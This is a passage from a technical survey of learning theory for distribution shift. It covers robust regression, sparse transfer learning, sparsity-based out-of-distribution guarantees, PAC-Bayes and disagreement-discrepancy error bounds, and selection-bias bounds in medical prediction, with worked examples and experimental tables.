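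The worst case is easiest to derive in the form that Stefansson, Vävinggren and Ribeiro (2026) use in *Distributionally robust linear regression through the lens of adversarial training*. Suppose the adversary moves each feature of example i by at most t_i. The prediction then changes by at most t_i · ‖β‖₁, so an error of size e_i can grow to e_i + t_i · ‖β‖₁. The root mean square of a sum is at most the sum of the root mean squares, and the two are equal if every t_i is proportional to e_i. Since the root mean square of the t_i is at most μ, the worst-case squared loss is

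( √( mean squared error ) + μ · ‖β‖₁ )².

The β that minimises this is the square-root Lasso estimate. If every example instead has the same budget, the method becomes adversarial training, which fits the model to inputs that an adversary has perturbed.

The ball is small and has an unusual shape, which limits what this result guarantees under distribution shift. Blanchet and colleagues choose the ball's size so that, with 95% confidence, β* is the best coefficient vector for at least one distribution in it. With 1,000 features, their formula gives μ = 0.11 for 10,000 examples and 0.011 for a million. The ball shrinks as the sample grows because it is meant to cover sampling error, but the gap between source and target stays the same. The ball need not even contain the source population. According to Blanchet and colleagues, if standard inequalities are used to ensure that it does, the ball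 shrinks only at the rate m_S^(−1/p), which is too slow to be useful with many features.

Because changing a label has infinite cost, every distribution in the ball must also have exactly the label frequencies of the sample. Each example keeps its label when its features move, so the relation between features and labels generally changes. This suits noisy or slightly miscalibrated measurements, such as those from a sensor that drifts while the quantity of interest stays the same. It doesn't describe covariate shift, in which the distribution of labels given the inputs stays the same.

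A user could set μ according to the expected shift instead of the sample size, but the ball applies the same limit to every feature. Suppose the label is x₁, which is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and a second feature is 0 throughout the source and 1 throughout the target. The ball needs μ = 1 to cover this change. But the adversary may then also move x₁ by 1, and for every μ above 0.71 the square-root Lasso sets both coefficients to zero.

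### Coefficients that differ in a few places

With some target labels, β* need not be the same in both populations. A learner can start from the source coefficients and estimate only the difference. (*Knowledge-Guided Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2025) shows that shrinking a target predictor towards prior knowledge in this way is again equivalent to minimising a worst case over a Wasserstein ball.)

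Ha and Chen (2025), in *When few labeled target data suffice*, derive a sparse difference from a causal model. The label causes the features, as a disease causes symptoms, and the features also affect one another. If the shift changes only the effects of q features on the others, the best source and target coefficients differ in at most those q places. Their method fits least squares on the source. It then minimises the squared error on the labelled target examples while limiting the ℓ₁ distance from the source coefficients. Up to constants and factors of log(1/δ), the excess target risk is at most

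q · log p/m_T + max{ p · log p/√(m_S · m_T), p² · log p/(m_S · m_T) }.

The first term is the error from finding and estimating the q changes using target labels. The rest comes from errors in the source coefficients. A learner that uses only target data can't achieve error below order p/m_T in this setting. Ha and Chen also prove that no method can achieve error below order q/m_T, even with unlimited source data and unlabelled target inputs.

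With 1,000 features and five changes, q · ln p is 35, so a few dozen target labels can replace about a thousand. This requires a large source sample. With 100 target labels, and ignoring constants and logarithms, it takes about 4 million source examples to make the source terms as small as the first term. The theorem also sets the limit on the ℓ₁ distance equal to the true distance between the source estimate and the best target coefficients, and a practitioner doesn't know that distance.

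Small differences in many coefficients are manageable too. *High-dimensional transfer learning with unaligned ordinal responses* (2026) restates a rate that Li and colleagues proved in 2022 for a method called Trans-Lasso. If the source and target coefficients differ by at most h in ℓ₁ distance, the squared coefficient error is of order

s · log p/n + min{ s · log p/m_T, h · √(log p/m_T), h² },

where n counts the source and target examples together. For s = 10, p = 1,000, n = 100,000, m_T = 200 and h = 0.1, the first term is 0.0007 and the minimum is h² = 0.01. The Lasso on the target labels alone would have 0.35. *Transfer Calibrated Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) applies the Lasso to the correction of an existing predictor and obtains the familiar rate, with s now counting the nonzero entries of the correction.

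A difference can also be simple without being sparse. In an example by Ha and Chen, the means of three features shift. A predictor trained so that its average prediction is the same in both populations has coefficients 47/272, 59/272 and 71/272, while the best target coefficients are all 68/272. Every coefficient has to change, but the learner can compute the ratio of the changes, 7 : 3 : −1, from unlabelled inputs and needs target labels only to estimate their overall size.

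### A guarantee for rules with few features

Aaronson, Lee and Li (2026), in *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, use sparsity without assuming linearity or requiring target labels. They start with a program that learns to tell cats from dogs on photographs whose top-left pixel is always red. Nobody expects the program to fail when that pixel is yellow, but a rule that swaps the two answers whenever the pixel isn't red fits the training photographs equally well. A theory based only on how well a rule fits the source data therefore can't explain why we expect the program to succeed.

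Their answer is that the intended rule does not use the pixel and therefore uses fewer features. For any rule h, let Feat(h) be the set of features that affect its output. A rule is k-sparse if this set contains at most k features. Let H_k be a class of functions of k inputs, such as linear rules, and suppose the learner may apply them to any k of the p features. In the simplest setting, a single true rule f labels both populations without errors and is k-sparse.

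Theorem 3 of Aaronson and colleagues then requires

m_S ≥ C · ( VC(H_k) + k · log p )/ε · log(1/(δε))

source examples, where VC(H_k) is the VC dimension of H_k and C is an unspecified constant. With probability at least 1 − δ, every k-sparse h that fits all of these examples has an error of at most ε on every target in which the features in A = Feat(h) ∪ Feat(f) have the same joint distribution as in the source. All other features may change in any way. The two populations may have no inputs in common at all.

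The proof is short. Whether h and f disagree on an input depends only on the features in A, which have the same joint distribution in both populations. The probability of disagreement is therefore the same in both, so R_T(h) = R_S(h). A theorem by Blumer and colleagues (1989) for a single population then bounds R_S(h). The learner doesn't need to know Feat(f), because the guarantee holds simultaneously for all sparse rules that fit the sample, although the targets it covers may differ from rule to rule.

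Theorem 4 allows the distributions on A to differ. It uses the weight ratio, the smallest ratio of an event's source probability to its target probability, taken only over events that depend on the features in A and have target probability at least ε. If this ratio is at least r, a source error below rε guarantees a target error below ε, so rε replaces ε in the sample size. For one relevant Gaussian feature whose variance doubles in the target, r is about 0.11 at ε = 5%, which multiplies the number of examples by about nine, apart from the logarithm. With many features, the ratio over all inputs could be close to zero, but a ratio over at most 2k features is much easier to keep away from zero.

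*The Role of Sparsity for Length Generalization in LLMs* (Golowich, Jelassi and colleagues, 2025) finds that sparsity plays a similar role under a different kind of shift. Its theory predicts that a language model will work on texts longer than those it was trained on if each predicted token depends on a small, fixed number of earlier tokens.

### The price of searching

The term k · log p pays for not knowing which features matter. Aaronson and colleagues derive it by treating the sparse rules as a union of M classes, one for each choice of k features. Suppose each class has VC dimension at most d and their union shatters D points. The union produces all 2^D labellings, so at least one of the classes must produce 2^D/M of them by itself. A class of dimension d can produce only a small fraction of all labellings once D is well above 2d. Combining the two facts gives D ≤ 4d + 10 · ln M. Since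 M is at most p^k,

VC dimension of the k-sparse class ≤ 4 · VC(H_k) + 10k · ln p.

For half-spaces (linear rules) on three features, VC(H_k) is 4. If the three features are chosen from a million, the bound is 16 + 30 · 13.8, or about 430, compared with a VC dimension of 1,000,001 for half-spaces on all million features.

This exaggerates how much the search for the relevant features widens the margin. With 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, Vapnik's margin for a dimension of 430 is 46 points. Applying the margin to each set of three features separately and taking a union bound, as SRM does with its classes, reduces it to 9.1 points. There are about 1.7 × 10¹⁷ such sets, but the margin depends on this number only through its logarithm. If the three relevant features were known in advance, the margin would be 6.5 points.

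The k · log p term already appeared in bounds for a single population. Yuan and Li (2020), in *Generalization Bounds for High-dimensional M-estimation under Sparsity Constraint*, prove that the gap between empirical and true risk is at most of order √(k · log p/m_S) for all k-sparse linear predictors at once. They also prove that the best-fitting k-sparse predictor has excess risk at most of order k · log p/m_S if the data come from a k-sparse model and the loss is suitably curved.

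Finding the best k-sparse rule can also take a lot of computation, because it can require trying every set of k features out of p. *Learning Juntas under Markov Random Fields* (2025), on rules that depend on k binary features, gives the time for such a search as p^O(k). The fastest known algorithm for uniformly distributed inputs still takes about p^(0.6k). The Lasso avoids the search by solving an easier problem, but its solution isn't guaranteed to be the sparse rule with the fewest errors. When it is a different rule, the theorems of Aaronson and colleagues don't cover it.

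### When no sparse rule is perfect

Real labels rarely follow any sparse rule exactly. For this case, Theorem 9 of Aaronson and colleagues brings back the joint error λ. Let opt be the lowest source error of any k-sparse rule, and let f* be the k-sparse rule that attains λ. The learner returns a k-sparse h with the fewest errors on the source sample. If the weight ratio on Feat(h) ∪ Feat(f*) is at least r, then with probability at least 1 − δ

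R_T(h) ≤ (opt + λ)/r + ε,

provided that m_S is at least a constant times ( VC(H_k) + k · log p + log(1/δ) )/(r² · ε²).

The proof of Theorem 9 differs from that of Ben-David and colleagues in one step. They bound target disagreement by source disagreement plus the largest change in disagreement over all pairs of predictors in H. Theorem 9 uses only the pair h and f*, whose disagreement can grow by a factor of at most 1/r from source to target, unless it is below ε.

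Suppose opt is 5%, λ is 12% and ε is 1%. If the relevant features have the same distribution in both populations, r is 1 and the bound is 18%. If r is ½, the bound is 35%. λ includes the effect of any concept shift and can't be estimated without target labels. It may also be larger for sparse rules than for a richer class.

### One changed pixel

The three approaches differ most clearly in an idealised version of the photographs. Each input has a million binary features, and the label is x₁. The feature x₂ is 0 in the source and 1 in the target, and all other features are independent fair coins in both. H contains the 1-sparse rules, which output a single feature, its opposite, or a constant.

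The HΔH bound is vacuous here, even though H is restricted to the simplest possible rules. H contains the rule that outputs x₂ and the rule that always outputs 0. They never disagree on the source and always disagree on the target, so half of the divergence is 1. The rule x₁ makes no errors on the source or the target, and λ is 0, but the bound on its target error is 0 + 1 + 0 = 100%.

SRM, with classes ordered by the number of features, picks the right rule, x₁. A constant is wrong on half of the source. Both x₁ and "x₁ XOR x₂", which is 1 if exactly one of the two features is 1, make no errors on the source, but the second rule belongs to a larger class and has a larger penalty. However, the guarantee for x₁ covers only its source error. If the target labels were x₁ XOR x₂, the source sample would look the same, SRM would choose x₁ with the same guarantee, and every target prediction would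 be wrong.

The sparse theorem gives a guarantee for the target. H has about two million members, so by a union bound, 1,751 source examples are enough to ensure with 95% confidence that every rule that fits them all has a source error of at most 1%. With that many examples, x₁ is almost certainly the only rule that fits them all. If the true rule is also x₁, then A contains only x₁. Since x₁ has the same distribution in both populations, the target error is also at most 1%.

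Aaronson and colleagues use this kind of example to criticise the older bounds, but the criticism doesn't apply to all of their successors. Some later distances hold the learned predictor fixed. If that predictor is x₁, its disagreement with any 1-sparse competitor is 0, ½ or 1, and is the same in both populations. These distances are therefore zero, and so is the bound if λ is zero. The bounds that use these distances become vacuous once H also contains the rules on two features, because x₁ and x₁ XOR x₂ always agree on the source and never on the target. Theorem 3 still covers the rule x₁ with this larger H.

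### What the sparse guarantee costs

The populations must match on the features of both the learned rule and the true rule. If the true rule is x₁, and x₂ is always 0 in the source and always 1 in the target, a learner allowed two features might return x₁ XOR x₂, which fits the source but is always wrong on the target, even though the distribution of x₁ hasn't changed. The features must also match jointly. If x₃ equals x₁ in the source but is independent of it in the target, each feature can have the same distribution in both populations, yet a learner that picks x₃ is wrong on half of the target. The theorem excludes this target for the same reason that the Lasso fails with identical features.

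A practitioner can use unlabelled inputs to compare the learned rule's features across the populations, but the true rule's features are unknown. If the true rule is k-sparse and makes no errors, it must be one of the k-sparse rules that fit the source sample. The practitioner could list those rules and measure how often each disagrees with the learned rule on unlabelled target inputs. The largest disagreement rate would bound the target error, apart from sampling error. In the pixel example, only x₁ fits when k = 1, so the bound is essentially zero. When k = 2, x₁ XOR x₂ also fits, and the bound rises to 100%.

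The guarantee for the target therefore depends on k, here through the assumption that the true rule uses only one feature. No source data can confirm this assumption, because x₂ never varies in the source. It is still more useful than assuming a small λ, since people can often judge whether it is plausible. For example, someone who knows what cats and dogs look like has good reason to think that one corner pixel doesn't determine which animal an image shows.

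The assumption also depends on what counts as a feature. Aaronson and colleagues connect this to a puzzle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman. An object is "grue" if it is green until 1 January 2030 and blue after that. All emeralds seen so far fit both "emeralds are green" and "emeralds are grue". "Green" is simpler in terms of colour and time because it doesn't involve the date, but it would be the more complicated concept for people whose basic words were "grue" and its counterpart "bleen". The pixel example can be rewritten in the same way. If a data set records z = x₁ XOR x₂ in place of x₁, the source sample looks exactly as before, but the sparsest rule that fits it is now z, which is wrong on every target input. Aaronson and colleagues respond by assuming that we perceive the world through distinguished features, such as separate visual and auditory channels.

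### Rules that depend on a few directions

In many data sets the individual coordinates have no special meaning. The first layer of a neural network, for example, usually mixes all of its inputs. Aaronson and colleagues therefore extend their theorems to subspace juntas, which are rules of the form g(Wx), where the matrix W reduces the p features to k numbers and g turns these into a label. The same proofs work when A is the space spanned by the rows of the learned rule's W and the true rule's W together. This space has at most 2k dimensions, and the two populations have to match, exactly or up to the weight ratio, only in their projections onto it.

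The price rises considerably, because there are infinitely many directions to search. Even a very simple g can lead to an infinite VC dimension. If g is the fixed function that outputs 1 whenever the whole-number part of its input is odd, there is only one g to choose from, but with at least two features, varying the direction is enough to shatter any number of points. For rules built from t polynomial conditions of degree at most ℓ, which include classifiers based on many common neural networks, the VC dimension is at most

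2 · ( k · p + t · binom(k + ℓ, ℓ) ) · log₂( 12t · (ℓ + 1) ),

where binom(k + ℓ, ℓ) is the number of ways to choose ℓ of k + ℓ items. This is linear in p, and Aaronson and colleagues show that it has to be. Half-spaces that depend on a single direction are simply all half-spaces, so with a million features the dimension is back to 1,000,001.

Dropping the preferred coordinates also weakens the preference for the intended rule. The rule x₁ XOR x₂ uses two features but only one direction, since its output depends only on whether x₁ + x₂ equals 1. Counting directions therefore makes it as simple as x₁ if g may be an interval. Even if only half-spaces are allowed, the rule "x₁ − x₂ is above ½" fits the source perfectly and always outputs 0 on the target.

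### Incomes in California and Texas

Aaronson and colleagues tested the link between sparsity and transfer by predicting whether people in the 2024 American Community Survey earned more than $50,000. They trained on California and tested on Texas, keeping only people in the 30 most common occupations, which left 81,451 people in California and 58,797 in Texas. They gave each category its own column, for a total of 711 columns, only 287 of which came from the ten features in the standard version of the task.

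The model was logistic regression with an ℓ₁ penalty, the classification counterpart of the Lasso. The experiment used 17 penalty strengths, each run on five random splits of the Californian data. The accuracies below are balanced, meaning that each is the average of the accuracy on people above the threshold and the accuracy on people below it.

| Columns used (average) | California, held out | Texas |
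|---|---|---|
| 8 | 82.45% | 81.72% |
| 52 | 86.74% | 86.08% |
| 102 | 87.54% | 86.81% |
| 164 | 87.62% | 86.79% |
| 449 | 87.73% | 86.24% |
| 672 | 87.67% | 82.89% |
| 702 | 87.63% | 77.29% |

Up to 164 columns, accuracy in Texas stays less than a point below accuracy in California, and adding columns improves accuracy in both states, or at least doesn't lower it. Beyond 164 columns, accuracy hardly changes in California but falls by almost ten points in Texas. The researchers also measured how much each column's distribution differed between the states. The largest difference among the columns in use rose at around 100 columns, close to where accuracy in Texas peaked.

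They call the result an association because they compared one column at a time and don't know which features determine income, while the theorems concern the joint distribution of the relevant features. Sparsity also explains only part of the drop. Between 672 and 702 columns, Texan accuracy falls by 5.6 points although the number of columns barely changes. The penalty was 200 times weaker by then, and a weaker penalty also allows larger coefficients, which probably cause much of the drop.

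Validation on California alone would have avoided most of the loss. The model with 449 columns scores highest on the held-out Californian data and is 0.6 points below the best result in Texas. The model with 102 columns scores only 0.19 points lower in California, about one standard deviation across the random splits. A researcher who chose the sparsest model within that margin would have picked the best model for Texas without seeing any Texan data.

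## What the bounds give when they are computed

Until recently, hardly anyone computed a bound for a shifted population. Breitholtz and Johansson (2022), in *Practicality of generalization guarantees for unsupervised domain adaptation with neural networks*, listed 25 published bounds and found that none had been computed in full in its original paper. Some researchers had computed parts of their bounds, mostly for models simpler than neural networks, as Blitzer and colleagues did with the Amazon reviews. Computing 22 of the 25 bounds requires target labels, usually for some version of λ. Many also contain a supremum over H, which is intractable for neural networks. In 2025 Chen and Xia still described existing theory as "non-estimable from samples".

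Only three of the bounds consist entirely of terms that one can estimate under covariate shift and overlap. Two of them measure the richness of H with quantities that nobody can compute for a large network. The third uses PAC-Bayes analysis, so it grows with how far training has moved the predictor instead of with the size of H. Breitholtz and Johansson therefore rebuilt the other two using PAC-Bayes analysis.

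### Paying for the distance from a prior

A PAC-Bayes bound covers a random predictor. Before seeing the data, the learner fixes a probability distribution π over predictors, called the prior. After training it chooses another distribution ρ, the posterior, and draws a predictor from ρ whenever it has to make a prediction. The version that Breitholtz and Johansson use comes from David McAllester. Take losses between 0 and 1, m source examples and a number γ between 0 and 1 that the learner fixes in advance. With probability at least 1 − δ, for every ρ at once,

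E_ρ[R_S(h)] ≤ (1/γ) · E_ρ[R̂_S(h)] + ( KL(ρ‖π) + ln(1/δ) ) / ( 2γ · (1 − γ) · m ),

where E_ρ is the average over predictors drawn from ρ and KL(ρ‖π) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the posterior from the prior.

For a neural network, both distributions are usually normal, each centred on its own set of weights, with the same standard deviation σ for every weight. The KL divergence is then the squared distance between the two sets divided by 2σ². It grows without limit as σ approaches zero, so the theorem gives no useful bound for a single trained network. Suppose a network has a million weights, σ is 0.03 and training moves each weight by 0.01. The KL divergence is about 55,600. With 40,000 examples, γ = ½ and δ = 0.05, the last term is 2.8, and the bound is vacuous. If training moved each weight by only 0.001, the last term would be 0.028, or 2.8 percentage points.

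Training from random weights soon moves a network far from any prior that ignores the data. Breitholtz and Johansson therefore followed a recipe by Dziugaite and colleagues for fitting the prior:

1. Set aside a random fraction α of the source sample and train the network on it for one pass. The resulting weights are the centre of the prior.
2. Continue training on the whole source sample. The final weights are the centre of the posterior.
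3. Compute the bound on the source examples that step 1 did not use.

The theorem still applies because the prior doesn't depend on the examples in step 3. The posterior may depend on them, and the KL divergence accounts for this dependence.

### Digits and chest X-rays

Breitholtz and Johansson built two tasks in which covariate shift and overlap hold by construction. The first is to separate the digits 0–4 from 5–9 in a mix of MNIST and MNIST-M, which shows the digits on photographs. The source contains eleven twelfths of the plain zeros and one twelfth of the zeros on photographs. The share of the digits on photographs rises by a twelfth with each following digit. The target consists of the remaining images, so a zero on a photograph is 11 times as common there as in the source, which is the maximum density ratio.

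The source for the X-ray task has 246,072 images and combines all of CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays, with a fifth of another collection, ChestX-ray14. The other 89,696 images of ChestX-ray14 are the target, and the largest density ratio is again about 11. The predictor has to recognise X-rays labelled "No Finding". For both tasks the researchers trained a small convolutional network (LeNet-5), a fully connected network and the much larger ResNet50. They shrank the X-rays to 32 by 32 pixels for most experiments.

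One of the four computed bounds, the importance-weighted bound, applies McAllester's theorem to the weighted loss. The theorem requires losses of at most 1, so the proof divides the weighted loss by the largest weight, M, and multiplies the resulting bound by M at the end. This makes the KL term M times as large, raising it from 2.8 points to 31 in the illustration. The MMD bound leaves the losses unweighted and adds the maximum mean discrepancy between the two input distributions.

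The remaining two come from Germain, Habrard and colleagues (2017), in *PAC-Bayes and Domain Adaptation*, and start from an identity for problems with two classes. Draw two predictors from ρ. Let d be the probability that they disagree on an input, and e the probability that both are wrong. Exactly one of them is wrong whenever they disagree, so the expected number of errors is d + 2e. It is also twice the average risk, and therefore

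E_ρ[R(h)] = ½d + e.

Unlabelled inputs are enough to estimate d, in the target as well as in the source. The additive bound adds to the source risk the change in ½d and the change in e between the populations, and the change in e requires target labels. The multiplicative bound uses covariate shift and overlap to replace the target's e with M times the source's e:

E_ρ[R_T(h)] ≤ ½d_T + M · e_S.

The bound gives every joint error the highest weight. A plain zero in the digit task has a true weight of 1/11, so the bound gives joint errors on plain zeros 121 times their true weight.

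All four bounds exceeded 1 on both tasks without fitted priors. Fitting the priors lowered the values sharply and made some of them informative. The additive bound was then the lowest on both tasks, with the importance-weighted bound only slightly above it. The multiplicative bound was generally higher. The large distance between the images raised the MMD bound, and no choice of predictor can reduce that distance.

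These results make the bounds look better than they are, for several reasons. The lowest bound used target labels, which Breitholtz and Johansson supplied for analysis. They also assumed that the importance weights were exact, approximated the average over ρ with five pairs of sampled networks, and ignored the sampling error of the MMD. The importance-weighted bound is lowest early in training, when the posterior is still close to the fitted prior and the KL term is close to zero. At that point the bound is little more than the network's weighted error on held-out source data.

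The bounds also failed as a stopping rule. The KL term grows as the weights move, so the bounds reached their minimum while further training was still improving the networks on the target. Among the three networks, the bounds were lower for those that did better on the target, but Breitholtz and Johansson consider this evidence inconclusive.

### Learned weights on census data

In *Anytime PAC-Bayes for Constrained Density-Ratio Networks under Covariate Shift*, Enabe and Provasi (2026) dropped the assumption that the weights are known. They trained a network to output the density ratio, constraining its output to average 1 over the source, and put the learned weights into a PAC-Bayes bound. They used a Portuguese bank's marketing records and five pairs of US states from a census income-prediction task. The median bound was 29.8%, which is far from vacuous.

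Whether the bounds held depended on the pair of populations. The researchers repeated each experiment with ten random seeds and counted how often the target error stayed below the bound.

| Difference in label frequency | Runs in which the bound held |
|---|---|
| none, or almost none (three pairs) | 100% |
| 6 points | 40% |
| 14 points | 30% |
| 42 points | 0% |

Enabe and Provasi plausibly attribute the failures to changes in the distribution of labels given an input, which the covariate shift assumption rules out, but the label frequencies alone don't prove this. If the target contains more people in well-paid occupations, high incomes will be more common there even when the assumption holds exactly. Errors in the learned weights could also have contributed, since the bound applies to the weighted source risk, which equals the target risk only if the weights are correct.

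An "anytime" version of the bound is designed to hold at all sample sizes simultaneously, so a practitioner can check it repeatedly during data collection. It is wider than the standard version, and on one pair (California to South Dakota) it held in 77% of cases, compared with 30% for the standard version. On the bank data it held in 2.5% of cases.

### From a random predictor to a trained network

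People usually deploy one fixed network, which a PAC-Bayes bound doesn't cover. Within a single population, Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026), in *Bound to Disagree*, get around this with a surrogate, a predictor h that has a good bound of its own. Whenever the deployed network f is wrong, either h is wrong too or the two disagree, so

R(f) ≤ R(h) + P(f and h disagree),

and unlabelled inputs are enough to estimate the last term. For a network with a test error of 5.8% on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the best version gave a bound of 17.4% with 99% confidence. For a network with a test error of 0.5% on MNIST, it gave 1.8%. A bound based on the size of the network's weights was over 300 million percent on MNIST.

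The best surrogate was a network trained on a random part of the data and tested on the rest, so this certificate also relies on a test set. The researchers measured the disagreement on about 9,000 held-out CIFAR-10 images. If these images had been labelled and the test error had been the same, Hoeffding's inequality would have given a bound of 7.4%. Their method is useful when the extra images have no labels.

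Under shift, unlabelled target inputs can be used to estimate how often f and h disagree on the target. But the surrogate's target risk also needs a bound, which again requires either the importance weights or λ.

### A critic in place of the truth

Rosenfeld and Garg (2023), in *(Almost) Provable Error Bounds Under Distribution Shift via Disagreement Discrepancy*, work directly with the trained model h. For any other predictor c, they define the disagreement discrepancy as

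Δ(h, c) = R_T(h, c) − R_S(h, c),

the rate at which h and c disagree on the target minus the rate at which they disagree on the source. If c is the true labelling function, these disagreement rates are the model's error rates, so the target error is exactly the source error plus Δ(h, truth). The truth on the target is unknown, so the method looks for a substitute with a larger discrepancy:

1. Train a classifier, the critic, to agree with h on source inputs and disagree with h on target inputs.
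2. Measure both disagreement rates on held-out inputs and subtract.
3. Add the difference to the model's source error, plus a sampling margin.

With m_S labelled source examples and u unlabelled target inputs for steps 2 and 3, the bound is

R_T(h) ≤ R̂_S(h) + Δ̂(h, c) + √( (4/m_S + 1/u) · ln(1/δ) / 2 ).

The margin comes from Hoeffding's inequality. A source example can raise the sum by 1/m_S if h and c agree and are both wrong, or lower it by 1/m_S if only c is wrong. Each source example therefore has a range of 2/m_S, and squaring this range produces the 4. With 10,000 source examples, 10,000 target examples and δ = 0.01, the margin is 3.4 points. Some of the benchmarks had as few as 68 target images, which raises the margin to more than 18 points.

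The spam filter has a 4% source error. If a critic agrees with the filter on familiar messages and disagrees on every message in the new language, the discrepancy is 10 points and the bound is 14% plus the margin, close to the 13.6% from the direct calculation. Unlike the other bounds that hold the predictor fixed, this one has no λ.

In place of λ, Rosenfeld and Garg assume that Δ(h, truth) is at most Δ(h, c). They argue that training chooses the critic to make the model look as bad as possible, whereas nobody chose the true labels for that purpose. They restrict the critic to linear classifiers on the network's learned features, and cite evidence that such classifiers can do well even under large shifts. They also note that, apart from sampling error, the assumption is equivalent to the bound. The theorem therefore adds little to the assumption, and its value depends on whether the assumption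 is easier to judge than the target error.

The assumption fails if the critics are too weak to represent what has changed. In the interleaved cells, no threshold critic has a discrepancy above 0.02. If the target's labels are reversed, the model with its cut at 0.37 misclassifies the whole target, but its bound is 2% plus the margin.

Domain-adversarial training makes this kind of failure more likely. We can turn a critic into a domain classifier by labelling an input "target" whenever the critic disagrees with the model. On an equal mixture of the two populations, this classifier's accuracy is (1 + Δ)/2. A representation that keeps every domain classifier below 55% accuracy therefore keeps Δ below 10 points, whatever the model's target error is.

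Training the critic is difficult as well. Earlier work encouraged disagreement by maximising the usual classification loss, and Rosenfeld and Garg show that a critic can make this objective as good as it likes while still agreeing with the model on most inputs. Their replacement penalises the critic when its score for the model's predicted class exceeds the average of its other scores. With two classes this is the ordinary logistic loss with the label flipped. They train several critics and keep the one with the largest held-out discrepancy. (Bayes inconsistency can still make them miss the largest disagreement.)

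Rosenfeld and Garg tested the method on 11 collections of images, including satellite pictures and tissue samples, with δ = 0.01. For networks trained without domain-adversarial methods, critics that used the full features gave valid bounds in every case, but these were 28 points from the true error on average. Critics that used only the logits, the network's final score for each class, gave bounds within 15 points of the true error, and these were valid for 98.9% of the shifts. For networks trained with domain-adversarial methods, the bounds from logits were valid for only 75% of the shifts.

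### Inputs that both populations share

Where the two populations overlap, the critic is supposed to agree with the model on a source input but disagree with it on a nearly identical target input. Mishra and Liu (2025) argue in *ODD* that this conflict makes critics more pessimistic than they need to be. They first train a domain classifier, then multiply the reward for disagreeing on each target input by the classifier's probability that the input comes from the target. This reduces the reward for disagreeing on inputs that could just as well come from the source.

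This also requires assuming that the model's errors within the overlap make up no larger a share of all target inputs than of all source inputs. That can fail even when the model's error rate within the overlap is the same in both populations. Suppose the overlap contains 20% of source inputs and 60% of target inputs, and the model is wrong on 5% of the overlapping inputs in each population. These errors make up 1% of all source inputs but 3% of all target inputs, so the assumption fails.

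Mishra and Liu repeated the earlier experiments on ten of the image collections and added a collection of online comments. They also included several methods that estimate the target error without bounding it. Average confidence averages the network's probability for its chosen class over target inputs. Average thresholded confidence sets a confidence threshold so that the share of source examples below it equals the source error, then reports the share of target inputs below that threshold. Confidence optimal transport compares the network's predicted probabilities with the source's label frequencies.

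| Method | Average distance from true error, ordinary training | Error not underestimated | Average distance, domain-adversarial training | Error not underestimated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | 10.9 points | 10% | 10.9 points | 3% |
| Average thresholded confidence | 6.6 | 29% | 8.3 | 20% |
| Confidence optimal transport | 7.0 | 25% | 8.1 | 18% |
| Disagreement discrepancy, features | 28.4 | 100% | 18.9 | 100% |
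| ODD, features | 25.4 | 99% | 16.6 | 93% |
| Disagreement discrepancy, logits | 15.3 | 99% | 8.8 | 75% |
| ODD, logits | 11.9 | 93% | 7.4 | 73% |

In all four comparisons, ODD brings the bounds closer to the true error but makes them fail more often. With δ = 0.01, a valid method should fail in at most 1% of cases, but ODD failed in 6.6% on logits with ordinary training. When these bounds failed, they were too low by 2.9 points on average. Mishra and Liu suspect that the failures occur because the domain classifier sometimes overestimates the overlap.

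In tests on 4,000 artificial data sets, the improvement grew with the overlap between the populations. The two methods give nearly the same result when the populations hardly overlap, which is when a guarantee would be most valuable.

### From one hospital to a nation

All these methods need inputs from individuals in the target population. A hospital that wants to know how its model would do on the whole US population may have only national statistics. *A Practical Upper Bound on Selection Bias Effects in Medical Prediction Models*, by Liu, Wang and Altman (2026), addresses this situation. It treats the hospital's patients as a sample from the national population, where each person's chance of selection depends on variables such as income, insurance and disability.

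The method requires full hospital records. From the target it requires the joint distribution of some of the selection variables, which census data can supply, and the mean and variance of every other candidate. Write a for the selection variables with known target distribution and b for the rest. The theorem is

R_T(h) ≤ E_S[ w(a) · φ(x, y, a) · ℓ(h(x), y) ],

where w(a) = p_T(a)/p_S(a) is the density ratio for the known variables and

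φ(x, y, a) = max over b of p_S(x, y | a, b) / p_S(x, y | a).

The proof assumes that, among people with the same a and b, whether someone is in the hospital's data is independent of their features and outcomes. The distribution of features and outcomes given a and b is then the same in both populations. For a given a, the target distribution is an average of these distributions over b, in unknown proportions, and an average is never larger than the maximum.

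An invented example shows how cautious the bound is. Suppose w is 1 and b records whether a patient is disabled. The model misses a disease in 15% of disabled patients and 1% of others, and raises a false alarm in 3% of disabled patients and 6% of others. Its total error is 18% for disabled patients and 7% for others, so no mixture of the two groups has an error above 18%. The theorem takes the maximum over the two groups separately for each combination of features and outcome. If each kind of error occurs at a single combination, the bound is 15% + 6% = 21%. With many combinations, it can be much higher.

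The variables in b are also unknown at first. The algorithm fits a selection model that makes the reweighted hospital data match the national means or variances, and keeps the variables whose coefficients are clearly different from zero. It then estimates the probabilities in φ by counting patients in each category. The theorem has no confidence parameter or sampling term, so the computed number is an estimate of a bound.

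Liu and colleagues tested the method by simulating selection among 255,612 participants in All of Us, a large US health study. They measured error by log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual outcome. The estimated bound was at or above the true target loss in 97% of cases, allowing for a small tolerance. It was 0.06 too high on average, and the excess was at most 0.17 in 95% of cases. Ordinary weighting by the known variables alone gave an estimate that was closer on average, 0.01 too low, but it was a valid upper bound in only 82% of cases. On fully synthetic data, the method's bound was valid in 90% of cases, while the best alternatives were valid in 50%.

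In a test with real selection, the source was MIMIC-IV, which holds records from a single Boston hospital, and the target was All of Us. For models that predict high blood pressure and type 2 diabetes, the bound came close to the true loss of performance and did much better than the alternatives. For deaths in hospital, there was no true value to compare the bound with.

The assumption about selection can fail if something outside the records affects who comes to the hospital. Small samples and strong selection can also leave some groups without any hospital patients, and the bound may then be too low. Liu and colleagues give three diagnostics for these problems, but the diagnostics rely on the known selection variables or on the algorithm's guesses about the others. They also note that the bound varies a lot between samples and that the method suits data with a small number of categorical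 variables.

### Bounds, estimates and a hundred labels

A proven bound holds with probability at least 1 − δ for every pair of populations that meets its assumptions, while a good estimate of target error should be close to the true error and is about as likely to be too low as too high. The estimators in the table were too low in at least 70% of cases, which makes them even less suitable for anyone who needs an upper limit. Rosenfeld and Garg tried to correct this by shifting or scaling the estimates until they reached a chosen rate of validity on all collections but one. On the remaining collection, the corrected estimates fell somewhat short of that rate and were further from the true error than the critic's bounds.

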